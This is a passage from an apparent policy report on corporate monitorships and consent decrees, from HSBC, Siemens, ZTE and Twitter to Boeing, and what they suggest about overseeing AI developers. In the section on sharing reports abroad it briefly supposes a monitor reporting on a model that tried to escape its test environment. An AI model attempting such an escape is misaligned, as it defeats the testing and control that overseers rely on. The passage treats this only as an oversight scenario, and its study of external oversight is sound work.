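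The more basic problem was that the department had no measures for judging whether the agreements reformed companies, as GAO found in a fuller report that December, also called *Corporate Crime* (2009). GAO recommended developing some. Counts of monitorships, such as the Fraud Section's annual figures, don't measure this. Researchers would need to compare later misconduct at similar companies with and without monitors, and even that comparison could mislead, because prosecutors might have assigned monitors to the worst companies.

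### Whom the monitor should serve

Legal scholars have disagreed about how close a monitor should be to the company. Vikramaditya Khanna and Timothy Dickinson, in *The Corporate Monitor* (2007), asked whether monitors were becoming "the new corporate czar". They thought monitors could deter wrongdoing in the right cases but worried about powerful outsiders with unclear obligations. They proposed that monitors owe legal duties to the company's shareholders.

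A legal duty to investors would give the company some protection against a wasteful or domineering monitor. It would fit an AI safety order less well, because a dangerous model could harm people who own no shares, and the monitor might hesitate to recommend an expensive delay that mainly benefited them.

Cristie Ford and David Hess were more concerned that monitorships achieved too little. For *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?* (2009), they interviewed people involved in monitorships and concluded that these often fell short of their promise to change how companies behave. They criticised narrow assignments and the heavy reliance on lawyers, especially former prosecutors and regulators. On their account, an honest monitor could still accomplish little beyond checking that a company had the right policies.

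Veronica Root examined the relationship between monitor and company in *The Monitor-"Client" Relationship* (2014). The quotation marks reflect an awkward arrangement in which the company pays the monitor but cannot direct the work as it would its own lawyer's, or expect the same confidentiality. The government relies on the monitor's reports but does not employ the monitor.

Root's description shows why monitors cannot realistically keep complete distance from the company. They need employees to talk to them, and employees may talk less freely to someone they regard as a prosecutor's agent. Yet a monitor who tries hard to win employees' trust may come to see problems as they do. Interviews and legal analysis can identify this tension but, unlike the Gujarat experiment on pollution audits, cannot show which arrangement produces the most accurate reports.

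### Twitter's assessor and pressure from the FTC

The government can also pressure an outside checker. X, formerly Twitter, says this happened to the assessor under its FTC order.

After hackers gained access to Twitter's internal systems, the FTC accused the company of inadequate security and of misleading users about it. An order issued in March 2011 required Twitter to run a security program and have an outside professional assess it every two years.

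From about May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter used phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for account security to target advertisements. Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019. In May 2022 it paid $150 million to settle government claims that it had violated the 2011 order and deceived users. The FTC also issued a stricter order, similar to Facebook's, with another 20-year term. The new order required a privacy program as well as a security program, and outside assessments of both.

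Elon Musk bought the company that October, and many of the people responsible for complying with the order soon left. One former executive testified that about half of the security program's controls no longer had a designated owner (Fortune, 2023). The FTC therefore had strong reasons to expect problems.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) resigned as Twitter's assessor in early 2023. In a deposition that June, EY partner David Roque said he had felt the FTC was "trying to influence the outcome of the engagement before it had started". He also said FTC staff had given EY a list of procedures they expected and had conveyed that they expected it to find deficiencies. The deposition passages come from X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision* (2026), which argues that the staff made a mockery of the assessor's independence.

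The list of procedures is the least troubling part, because an assessor left to choose its own tests may choose weak ones, as Gray found with PwC's reviews. Telling an assessor what the tests should find is much harder to defend. According to the petition, Roque also testified that if EY's report "didn't have [certain] findings", the firm should expect the FTC to "follow up very significantly". X's lawyers added the word "certain", and the short quotation doesn't make clear which findings he meant. FTC staff could properly have warned that they would question a clean report on a company that had just lost most of its privacy and security leaders. But making clear that only a critical report would satisfy them would have damaged the assessment, even if the criticism was deserved.

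The petition also objects to the FTC's demand for information about journalists to whom Musk had given access to internal documents, and says it is hard to imagine a legitimate purpose for it. But Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in February 2024 that Musk had directed staff to give an outsider unlimited access to the company's systems, and that security employees had stepped in to protect users' private data. Whether outsiders could read that data was relevant to a privacy order. The journalists' names were more sensitive, and the FTC could probably have investigated the risk without demanding all of them at the start.

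In July 2023 X asked a federal court to end or narrow the order and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. The US Department of Justice opposed X in its *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023). Judge Thomas Hixson refused both requests that November, concluding that the court "lacks the power" to relieve X of its duties under the FTC's administrative order (Insurance Journal, 2023). Judge Kelly had faced a similar division between court and agency orders in the Facebook case. Because the court lacked that power, Hixson did not have to decide whether FTC staff had put improper pressure on EY.

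X had meanwhile found a more favourable assessor in FTI Consulting, which the FTC approved as EY's replacement. FTI reported in 2023, and X declared itself "vindicated", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Says Outside Report Shows It Followed FTC Privacy Order* (2023). X says in its petition that FTI's next assessment, covering the two years to May 2025, found no material violations. X may have repaired its program by then, or FTI may have been more lenient. Outsiders can hardly tell which, because the petition quotes FTI's praise but blacks out much of the supporting detail.

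X filed the petition in May 2026, asking the FTC to set the order aside or end it by the close of the year. It said compliance had cost nearly $17 million since 2022. It also argued that the order diverts engineers from innovation and, because xAI belongs to the same group of companies, hampers American leadership in AI.

MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reports that Iowa and 11 other states supported X, while privacy groups opposed it. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter noting that Musk knew about the order when he bought the company. Public comments closed on 2 July 2026, and the FTC (2026) said the commissioners would then vote. The order lasts until 2042 unless they end it early.

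### Remedies for capture

Courts and agencies have tried several ways of making outside checkers more independent, mostly without measuring the results.

| Remedy | Where it has been used | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, fixed pay from a central fund, re-checks and a later accuracy bonus | Gujarat's pollution audits | Strong for the whole package there, but much weaker for any single part |
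| Government approval of the company's choice | The Facebook and Twitter orders | Weak. The FTC had a say in choosing PwC, which still missed or excused serious problems at Facebook |
| Committees that review the choice of monitor | The Justice Department, after the Zimmer case | Fair on procedure, because GAO found that prosecutors followed the rules. It did not measure whether monitors did better work |
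| Bans on working for the company before or after the job | Justice Department monitors and Microsoft's Technical Committee | Weak. The bans remove an obvious temptation, but no comparison shows how much they improve reports |
| A record of changes that the client suggested | Promontory's settlement | Untested, although it directly addresses what went wrong |
| Fines and suspensions for the checker | Deloitte, PwC and Promontory | Unclear |

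The fines probably frightened other consultants, but the New York cases cannot show whether they led to better reports, because all three firms had written their disputed reports before the first penalty in 2013. The suspensions may have hurt more than the fines, since a consulting firm barred from new work can lose clients permanently. The Irish Times' *Deloitte agrees to one-year suspension* explains that New York could impose the suspensions because the consultants needed its permission to see confidential supervisory information. An AI auditor that gets all its information from the developer would not depend on a regulator for access.

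Moving control of the monitor's pay from the company to the government could also lead to disputes like the one over Bromwich's fees at Apple. A judge or magistrate could set the fee instead, before the work begins.

A monitor could easily record the changes suggested by both the company and the regulator. Deloitte had to keep a list of recommendations that banks rejected and meet the regulator every month, according to Better Markets' *Deloitte Pays New York $10 Million Penalty, Halts Service* (2013). Promontory's promise covered changes suggested by its clients, but not by the regulator. If EY had also had to record the date and exact wording of every request from FTC staff, a judge or Congress could have seen whether the staff were asking for better tests or for a particular result.

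## Monitors abroad and who may read their reports

A large AI developer may have engineers in several countries and customers in almost every country. A monitor appointed under an American order could therefore have to go abroad for records, and other governments could have good reasons to want the findings. HSBC, a British bank operating in more than 60 countries and territories, had an American monitor from 2012 to 2017. Foreign laws hindered his work, and there was then a long dispute over who could read his reports.

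### HSBC's promise of access

In December 2012 HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department. Drug traffickers had laundered about $881 million through its American subsidiary, and the bank had also handled payments for customers under US sanctions. HSBC paid more than $1.9 billion and accepted Michael Cherkasky, a former New York prosecutor, as its monitor. He took on a similar role for the US Federal Reserve and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which had brought their own actions against the bank.

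According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), every report went to HSBC, the Justice Department and those two regulators. HSBC promised Cherkasky access to all the information, documents, facilities and employees he reasonably requested, but that promise could not bind the governments of the countries where the bank kept its records. He needed foreign regulators' agreement to see confidential customer information, and he got it by assuring them that his reports would stay secret.

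He still met a lot of resistance. BuzzFeed News, relying largely on unnamed people familiar with his work, reports that HSBC told his team in Switzerland they could not "dig around" in customers' accounts. Swiss law makes it a crime for bank staff to reveal clients' information and forbids anyone to act for a foreign government in Switzerland without permission. The team eventually asked the British regulator to intervene. In Sri Lanka, the team had to promise not to look into politicians' accounts, and then gave up because officials would not deal with its visa requests. In Beijing, officers who refused to give their names questioned a team member at his hotel.

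Hong Kong mattered most, because it produced nearly half of HSBC's profits in 2015. Two people told BuzzFeed News that the bank's general counsel had said its business in China was not ready for an intensive review. Employees due for interviews were often called away at the last moment. No secrecy law required either, so the bank itself may have caused part of the obstruction.

HSBC's own compliance staff in the United States had similar trouble. ICIJ's *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine* reports that foreign branches often ignored their questions about who owned an account. When lawyers recovering money for victims of a Ponzi scheme obtained an American subpoena, the Hong Kong branch replied that it was "outside the jurisdiction of U.S. courts". Cherkasky was in a stronger position than those lawyers because the parent company had promised to cooperate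 and risked prosecution if it did not.

Former members of his team also say that HSBC never told them about a large money-laundering network in Hong Kong. One of them says in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Money-laundering ring pushed $4billion through HSBC* (2021) that the bank "waited to be asked". A monitor who can request any document may not know which one to request. The 2020 Facebook order handles this better because it requires the company to volunteer all material facts to its assessor.

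### Five years of critical reports

Cherkasky found serious problems despite the obstruction. The Justice Department's summary of his first review, in April 2014, said HSBC's customer data was unreliable and its branches did not share it properly. His next report, in January 2015, ran to more than a thousand pages, including separate reviews of six countries. It credited the bank with progress but called the pace too slow on culture and compliance technology. Some senior managers had pressed internal auditors until a final audit report became more favourable to the business.

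In 2016 the monitor still could not certify that HSBC was able to detect violations, as American Banker's *HSBC Hasn't Adhered to Terms of U.S. Prosecution Agreement* reports. Reuters (2016) adds that affiliates in some countries had struggled to get information about their customers. In March 2017 the Justice Department told the court that the bank's problems were "systemic".

HSBC told shareholders that Cherkasky's final report noted "significant progress", but also potential instances of financial crime and areas where he believed the bank was "not yet adequately managing financial crime risk". In December 2017 prosecutors announced that HSBC had met its obligations, and they moved to dismiss the charges.

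They were entitled to do so because the agreement let them decide "in [their] sole discretion" whether HSBC had breached it. HSBC says it is much safer than it was in 2012, and by 2017 its financial-crime staff had grown from a few hundred to about 5,000. But the public could not check that claim against the reports.

### A German monitor at Siemens

Siemens, the German engineering company, had a monitor from its own country. It pleaded guilty in the United States in 2008, and the Securities and Exchange Commission accused it of making at least 4,283 payments, worth $1.4 billion, to bribe foreign officials. Its monitor, the former German finance minister Theo Waigel, could deal with German employees and officials as a fellow German. The plea agreement also required Siemens to hire an American lawyer to advise him, Joseph Warin, who knew what the American agencies expected.

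According to Contreras (2017) in *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice*, Siemens's monitor, Waigel, reviewed the company's activities in 20 countries over four years and looked at narrower questions in or relating to 19 more. His team read more than 51,000 documents and interviewed or met 2,300 employees. Siemens could also show him privileged material under an arrangement meant to preserve the privilege. The company adopted all 152 of his recommendations.

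His nationality probably helped, but it can't explain the whole difference from HSBC. Siemens had replaced much of its top management before the monitorship began, and its new leaders wanted to show that they had broken with the past. An engineering company also holds far less information that bank secrecy laws protect.

### French monitors and a French gatekeeper

France's 1968 blocking statute, broadened in 1980, bars anyone from giving a foreign authority economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, unless a treaty allows it. An individual who does so risks six months in prison or a fine of €18,000.

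In a 1987 case involving the French company Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court ruled that this law does not stop an American judge from ordering a French company to produce documents. A company may therefore have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

Technip and Alcatel-Lucent settled American foreign-bribery cases in 2010, and Total did so in 2013. The American authorities accepted French monitors for all three. The monitors sent their reports to the Central Service for the Prevention of Corruption, a small body attached to the French justice ministry. It checked that the reports complied with the 1968 law before passing them on to the United States. Its successor, the French Anti-Corruption Agency, has a similar role under a 2016 law.

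A gatekeeper makes the transfer lawful, but it also lets a government delay a report or remove parts of it. France had a strong reason to cooperate in these cases because each company otherwise faced a possible criminal trial in the United States. It might be less cooperative if a report described how a French AI developer trains its models and was going to a country with competing developers.

More recently, French authorities have done more of this work themselves. American prosecutors settled with the bank Société Générale in 2018 and the aircraft maker Airbus in 2020 without appointing monitors, partly because the French agency would check both companies' compliance programs.

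### ZTE's two overseers

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, had two American overseers at the same time. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty to charges that included illegally shipping American technology to Iran. Judge Ed Kinkeade of the federal court in Dallas put the company on three years' probation and appointed James Stanton, a local lawyer, as its monitor.

A year later the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible. It banned American companies from supplying ZTE, whose main business nearly stopped within weeks. To get the ban lifted, ZTE agreed in June 2018 to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept a "special compliance coordinator" for ten years. The ban was lifted on 13 July, after ZTE deposited the escrow money. The department chose Roscoe Howard,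 a former US attorney, as the coordinator.

| | Court-appointed monitor | Commerce Department coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to | The judge | The Commerce Department, while also reporting to ZTE's leadership |
| Subject | Compliance with export controls during probation | Compliance with export controls by ZTE and its affiliates worldwide |
| Access | Narrower at first, then at least equal to the coordinator's | Set by ZTE's settlement with the department |
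| Term | March 2017 to March 2022, after an extension | Ten years from 2018 |

Kinkeade closed the gap in access in October 2018, when he ordered ZTE to give Stanton at least the same access as the coordinator. He also found that ZTE's lies had violated its probation as well, and he extended the probation by two years. If two outsiders will monitor the same company, an order should give them the same access from the start. Otherwise the company can limit one of them to the narrower set of rights, and the two may reach different conclusions from different records.

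The supply ban gave the Commerce Department more power over ZTE than prosecutors had over HSBC, because the department could use it without winning a trial. But American pressure could not change Chinese law, and later that October China passed a law forbidding anyone in the country to give evidence to foreign criminal authorities without the government's approval. Its Data Security Law of 2021 applies a similar rule to any data stored in China that a foreign court or law-enforcement agency requests. A monitor who wanted training logs from a data centre in China could now need the Chinese government's permission, even if the developer wanted to cooperate.

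### The fight over HSBC's report

Monitors' reports usually stay secret because the agreements require it. HSBC's agreement kept them non-public unless the Justice Department decided that releasing them would help it do its job, or the law required their release. The parties explained in the agreement that the reports would contain confidential business information and that publication could discourage cooperation.

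Judge John Gleeson tested those reasons. He had approved HSBC's agreement in 2013 on condition that he could watch how the parties carried it out, and in 2015 he ordered the government to file Cherkasky's latest report with the court. Hubert Dean Moore, a borrower who was in a dispute with HSBC over his mortgage, then asked to see it. Gleeson (2016), in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A*, considered four arguments for keeping it sealed:

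- Employees would talk less freely to the monitor. Gleeson answered that he could remove their names, and that the American review alone had involved more than 300 interviews.
- Criminals could use the report as a "road map". He thought most of it too general for that and was willing to black out the rest.
- Regulators might refuse to share a monitor with the Justice Department in future. He gave this little weight, because the department had chosen to file a criminal case in a public court.
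- Foreign regulators would feel misled and restrict the monitor's access. He accepted this, and kept five of the six country reviews sealed.

Gleeson ordered the release of most of what remained. Cherkasky had told the court that a redacted version would not necessarily harm his work, although he thought it would lack important context.

The Second Circuit reversed the order in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017). In keeping with the Fokker decision, it held that a judge has "no roving commission" to supervise prosecutors carrying out such an agreement. Gleeson could have stepped in if he had learned of real impropriety, for example from a whistleblower's letter, but the bank's slow progress was not impropriety. Because he had no power to supervise the agreement, he did not need the report for his work as a judge, so the public's right to see court documents did not apply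 to it.

Dennis Kelleher of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, objected that the department had delegated its work to someone whom HSBC was paying. He said in American Banker's *HSBC monitor report will remain sealed, appeals court rules* that, with the report sealed, the public could not tell whether Cherkasky or the department was doing the work properly. Brandon Garrett, a law professor who filed a brief in the case, had made the public-interest argument the year before, writing that there was "cause for real concern" in what had emerged about the bank's progress (Garrett 2016). Elise Bean, who led the US Senate's investigation of HSBC, supported the settlement at first but came to see the secrecy as its "death knell".

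The Second Circuit's ruling matters less for a consent decree, because the judge who enters a decree has a continuing duty to enforce it. In a 2014 case about jails in Erie County, New York, the same court gave the public access to compliance reports that experts had filed with the judge overseeing a settlement. But in 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington refused access to a consultant's reports on the insurer AIG, because they had played no part in the judge's decisions. If an AI developer's monitor has to file reports with a judge who will use them, the public has a good chance of seeing at least part of them. If the reports go only to an agency or to state attorneys general, the public may get only a summary, as under Meta's settlement of August 2026.

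### The Siemens reports under freedom-of-information law

A report in an agency's files may still be open to a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies, and even then they must release any parts the exemption does not cover.

100Reporters, a nonprofit news organisation, asked the Justice Department in July 2013 for its records on the Siemens monitorship. The department refused to release anything, and 100Reporters sued. Siemens and Waigel joined the case to oppose disclosure. According to Courthouse News, Waigel said that because he had promised Siemens confidentiality, disclosure could harm his reputation and future monitors' access. By the end of 2015 the department had released about 500 pages, many with passages blacked out, and was withholding another 4,293 in full.

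Judge Rudolph Contreras initially accepted that much of this material was confidential commercial information, which Exemption 4 protects. But he asked to read one of Waigel's annual work plans and one of his reports to check that the department was not withholding too much. Siemens had described the work plans as full of details about its operations, contracts and bids. In a second opinion in the same case, Contreras (2018) found that the third-year plan mostly described in general terms what Waigel had done and would do next. Only one paragraph in the section on the areas Waigel would examine contained business information.

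He ruled that the department could withhold some personal details and internal deliberations, but had to separate out and release whatever the exemptions did not cover. In *DOJ Required to Produce to Media Organization Certain Information Related to Siemens*, the law firm Weil warned its clients that the decision upended a "longstanding presumption" of confidentiality. That overstates the change a little, since the company's commercial secrets stayed protected. The ruling still shows why someone other than the company and the department should read a report before accepting that all of it must be secret.

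The following year, in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader, the Supreme Court made Exemption 4 easier to use by holding that a company need not prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Information can qualify if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An AI developer could therefore probably protect details of its training methods more easily than Siemens could have protected its bids. But a monitor's description of his own interviews and tests would still be hard to classify as commercial information.

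### Why HSBC's report stayed secret

The journalist Jason Leopold and his employer, BuzzFeed, used the same law to request Cherkasky's January 2015 report. Their request went to the same judge but ended differently, partly because Exemption 8 protects reports on bank supervision very broadly. In March 2024 an appeals court sent the case back to Contreras. Rogers (2024), writing for the court, explained that the department also had to show how releasing each part of the report would cause foreseeable harm.

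Contreras then read the report himself and in January 2026 let the department withhold all of it. He doubted that disclosure would make a bank in HSBC's position cooperate much less, because it had agreed to cooperate fully "on pain of prosecution". But he thought individual employees would become more guarded if they knew that information damaging to the bank might come out, even without their names. He found that this loss of candour justified withholding many of the findings, though not the "mundane" passages on how the monitor had worked.

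Judge Contreras decided *Leopold v. DOJ* on the argument about foreign regulators. An official of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority swore that the agency had expected the whole report to stay confidential and believed that publishing it would be a crime under British law. The agency might refuse to share such material if outsiders might obtain it through foreign courts. Contreras concluded that releasing even a harmless page could make foreign regulators less willing to help future monitors.

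This reasoning is plausible, but it lets the country that insists on the most secrecy set the rule for everyone. The Justice Department had already published summaries of Cherkasky's findings for years, including the embarrassing episode with the auditors, and the monitorship had continued. BuzzFeed's side appealed, and the case was still pending in July 2026. By then the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had filed a brief supporting the department, *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ D.C. Circuit* (2026). The groups point out that the report also contains material from regulators in Hong Kong and Malaysia, and they predict that banks and examiners would stop writing down difficult conversations if such reports could become public.

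An AI developer could not rely on Exemption 8, which covers financial institutions. The department would have to use other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, law-enforcement records or classified information. It could still argue that a foreign government had shared its own test results in confidence, but it would have to connect the harm from disclosing them to one of those exemptions.

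### From a national order to a foreign reader

HSBC's reports lawfully reached a foreign regulator, so an American order for an AI developer could also provide for sharing reports with one. Each of the following steps would have to work.

| Step | How it has worked | Where it may break |
|---|---|---|
| The order names the foreign recipient | HSBC's agreement sent every report to the British regulator | If the order names nobody, the American agency decides whether to share. Even a named recipient usually can't enforce the order, because it is not a party |
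| The monitor obtains the records lawfully | Foreign regulators let Cherkasky see confidential information | Bank secrecy, a blocking statute or employees' privacy rights, which Volkswagen cited, may keep records out of the report |
| The report crosses the border lawfully | A French authority checked reports before sending them to the United States | The gatekeeper may refuse, or export controls may cover the technical details |
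| The recipient keeps the report confidential | British law binds the regulator and the monitor to secrecy | A court or information law in the recipient's country may open the report |
| The recipient can act on the findings | The British regulator had brought its own action against HSBC | A recipient with no power over the developer can only ask questions |

An American consent decree can require a developer's monitor to send the European Commission a report on a model that tried to escape its test environment, and require the developer to consent to the transfer. The monitor would prepare a version of the report without the model's weights or training code, and American officials would check it against export controls. The Commission would agree in writing to keep the report confidential. It could still act on the report because the EU's AI Act lets it demand information from makers of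 general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

The arrangement would be more durable if the Commission made the developer's commitments binding under its own law and agreed with the American agency on a single monitor, as the American and British authorities did for HSBC. The Commission would then have its own right to the reports, and an American agency that lost interest could not end that access.

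Sharing reports with an international body would be harder to arrange. Few such bodies have any power over private companies, so the body would normally depend on a member government to pass on the findings and act on them. Its files may be well protected from courts, as the United Nations' archives are under a 1946 convention, but its members may include governments whose companies compete with the developer or whose armed forces want to know what the model can do. The American agency would probably refuse to send a full report unless the body could keep it from those members, and might offer only a short summary of whether the developer had passed its tests.

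## Penalties, changes and early endings

A developer that withholds training logs from its monitor could face contempt fines, civil penalties or a criminal trial, depending on the kind of order it broke. Someone in government must first notice the breach and decide that it is worth pursuing, and a later administration may decide otherwise.

### Contempt of court

In early 2023 Twitter missed a deadline for handing over data from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant, because it first wanted to challenge an order that barred it from telling him about the warrant. Judge Beryl Howell had set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling every day after that. Twitter complied on the third day and owed $350,000, but a ten-day delay would have cost it more than $51 million.

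A judge enforcing a consent decree has the same power. These fines, known as civil contempt, are meant to make a company obey, so they stop when it does. The party asking for them must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a tougher standard than in most civil cases, but not that the company meant to disobey. The company has a good defence if it cannot comply, or if the order left fair doubt about whether its conduct was wrong. Apple could have argued that the 90-day clause in its e-books injunction left such doubt.

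A judge who wants to punish past disobedience faces stricter rules. In United Mine Workers v. Bagwell (1994), a Virginia judge had fined a union more than $64 million for violating his limits on its conduct during a strike. The Supreme Court held that the $52 million still at issue was a criminal punishment, which required a jury trial. A judge could still quickly fine an AI developer for each day it withheld its logs from the monitor. But if the developer had deleted the logs, daily fines could not bring them back, and a large punitive fine would probably require a criminal trial.

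### FTC penalties and how courts count violations

A company that breaks an FTC consent order can be sued for civil penalties, up to a maximum for each violation. If it keeps disobeying the order, each day counts as a separate violation.

The maximum civil penalty has been $53,088 since January 2025 (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). It normally rises with inflation each year, but Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had stopped statisticians from producing the October 2025 inflation figure.

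One violation that lasts a year could therefore cost at most 365 × $53,088, or $19,377,120. That is slightly more than X says it has spent obeying its order since 2022. A large AI developer could easily gain more than $19 million by releasing a model a month early.

The total changes enormously if a court counts the violations differently.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
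|---|---|---|
| One refusal to hand over logs, lasting a year | 365 | $19.4 million |
| 40 separate logs, each withheld for a year | 14,600 | $775 million |
| A false claim about an audit, sent once to each of a million customers | 1,000,000 | $53.1 billion |

These are maximums, and courts can set penalties far below them. Reader's Digest broke an FTC order by mailing almost 18 million imitation checks and similar promotions. An appeals court agreed in 1981 that every mailing was a separate violation, but upheld a penalty of only $1.75 million, about ten cents each. Judges consider a company's good faith, the harm it caused, its ability to pay and what it gained. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 equals the current maximum for about 94,000 violations, but Facebook agreed to pay it without a court counting the violations.

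A large developer can tolerate a $19 million penalty, but probably not one of $775 million. A company that expects the smaller penalty has little reason to fear the FTC unless the agency also obtains an injunction in the same lawsuit, which would let a judge hold the company in contempt if it continued to refuse.

### Boeing's broken agreement

Prosecutors have a stronger threat, and Boeing is the best recent test of whether they will carry it out. Two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about flight-control software. The department signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement with Boeing the same day. Boeing admitted responsibility and promised to improve its compliance program, but did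 not have to accept a monitor.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. That May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to create and enforce a proper anti-fraud program. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept probation and an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of monitor, as he recalls in *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (N.D. Tex. 2025).

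The judge did not get a stronger monitor. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked him to dismiss the charge. Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for victims' families, and safety and quality measures, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Instead of a monitor, it would have an "Independent Compliance Consultant" of its own choosing, who would report to the government and recommend improvements.

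The department said that a trial would be risky and that Boeing had made "meaningful progress". O'Connor called the risk "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. Boeing had also agreed that the department alone would decide whether the company had breached the 2021 agreement. He concluded that the new deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but still granted the dismissal. The law let him refuse only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, given no real reasons or ignored the victims' rights, and he found that they had done none of these.

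Some of the families appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled against them in March 2026. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) held that they could no longer challenge the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had freed the department from it. The same court had rejected their challenge in 2023 as premature, and their lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that they were now too late. The judges also said they had no power to review whether dropping the charge served the public interest. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that in May the court refused to rehear the case.

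Boeing did pay for its breach, and it has slightly more outside oversight than in 2021, when it had no consultant. Prosecutors can still refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement. But in 2024 the department insisted that Boeing could not reform itself without an independent monitor, and less than a year later it accepted a consultant of Boeing's choosing. Boeing supplies the armed forces, and a conviction could have put its government contracts at risk. Prosecutors might be just as reluctant to try an AI developer that the government relies on.

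### Enforcement by people outside the case

Outsiders who benefit from a consent decree have much the same problem as the families. Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores (1975) arose from an antitrust decree that required a trading-stamp company to offer shares to retailers who had used its stamps. One retailer complained that the company had made its prospectus deliberately gloomy to discourage retailers from buying. The Supreme Court rejected the securities claim because the retailer had bought no shares. The Court also observed that people who are not parties to a consent decree cannot enforce it, even if the parties intended it to benefit them.

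Lower courts have made some exceptions and let outsiders enforce a decree, especially when it clearly gives them that right. Without such a clause, a hospital that bought an AI model because of a court-ordered audit could not ask the judge to step in if the developer cancelled the audit. It would have to persuade the agency or state that obtained the decree to act.

### Changing a decree

A company that wants to escape part of a decree can ask the judge to modify it. In 1979 officials in Boston agreed to a decree requiring them to build a jail with one inmate per cell. The inmate population then grew faster than forecast, and the sheriff asked to put two men in some cells. Ruling on his request in Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail (1992), the Supreme Court relaxed an older test requiring a "grievous wrong". The party asking for a modification must now show a significant change in the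 facts or the law, and its proposal must suit that change. It ordinarily cannot rely on a change it expected when it signed.

Under Rufo, an AI developer that had agreed to keep its training logs in a particular format could probably get that requirement modified if a new training method made the format useless. It would have a much weaker case if it argued that competitors were releasing models faster, since any developer signing a decree today would expect that.

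Release from a consent decree is easier to get when both sides want it. In 2025 the parties to a 1979 lawsuit over discrimination in federal hiring jointly asked Judge Reggie Walton to release the government from their decree. He agreed at a hearing, according to the order in *Luevano v. Ezell*.

A judge can also refuse a joint request. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued a New York ironworkers' union over racial discrimination in 1971. A court was still supervising how the union assigned members to jobs when the agency and the union proposed a new decree that would have reduced the supervision and eventually ended it. The expert assisting the judge objected that minority members were still getting fewer hours of work and that the union kept poor records (*EEOC v. Local 580*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024).

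The trial judge rejected the proposal. In February 2026, 55 years after the suit began, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld his decision. The union had ignored orders to keep good records, so nobody had reliable data on how it was treating its members (Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog, 2026). An AI developer's incomplete training logs could likewise keep its monitor in place.

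### Monitors dismissed early since 2025

Monitorships under criminal settlements have been easier to end, because prosecutors can usually end them without proving that anything has changed. For the review that accompanied Galeotti's memo, the Criminal Division's general criteria included how long an agreement had run, how much the company's risks had fallen and how mature its compliance program was.

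Guidepost Solutions lists three companies whose monitorships ended early: Glencore, a commodities trader; NatWest, a British bank; and Stericycle, which disposes of medical waste. The department also ended a non-prosecution agreement with Albemarle, a chemicals maker, before it was due to expire.

The department has said little in public about why it chose these companies. Glencore reported $142 million in monitoring costs for 2023 and 2024, according to CryptoRank, which is substantial grounds for complaint whatever the monitors achieved. NatWest and the shipbuilder Austal USA accepted stricter reporting duties in exchange for losing their monitors. The government still gets some information under that arrangement, but it comes from the companies' own staff.

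The US Justice Department did not end every monitorship early. iTiger's *Binance Nears Agreement to Exit US Justice Department Compliance Oversight* reports that the department kept the monitor at TD Bank. It also extended the monitorship at Balfour Beatty Communities, which runs military housing, to June 2026 to allow more time to test the company's controls.

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance is the most uncertain case. It was negotiating with prosecutors to drop its monitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025), but the Justice Department does not appear to have confirmed a deal. In 2026 two members of Congress, Casten and Meeks, asked for updates on Binance's separate Justice Department and Treasury monitorships, citing reports that more than $1 billion had flowed through the exchange to Iran-backed groups.

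FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026) reports that by October the department was reviewing whether Binance had complied with its 2023 settlement. Prosecutors had not accused Binance or its staff of wrongdoing in that inquiry, which could end without charges. Still, dismissing the monitor in 2025 would have removed an independent source of evidence shortly before prosecutors needed it.

### The end of the Teamsters decree

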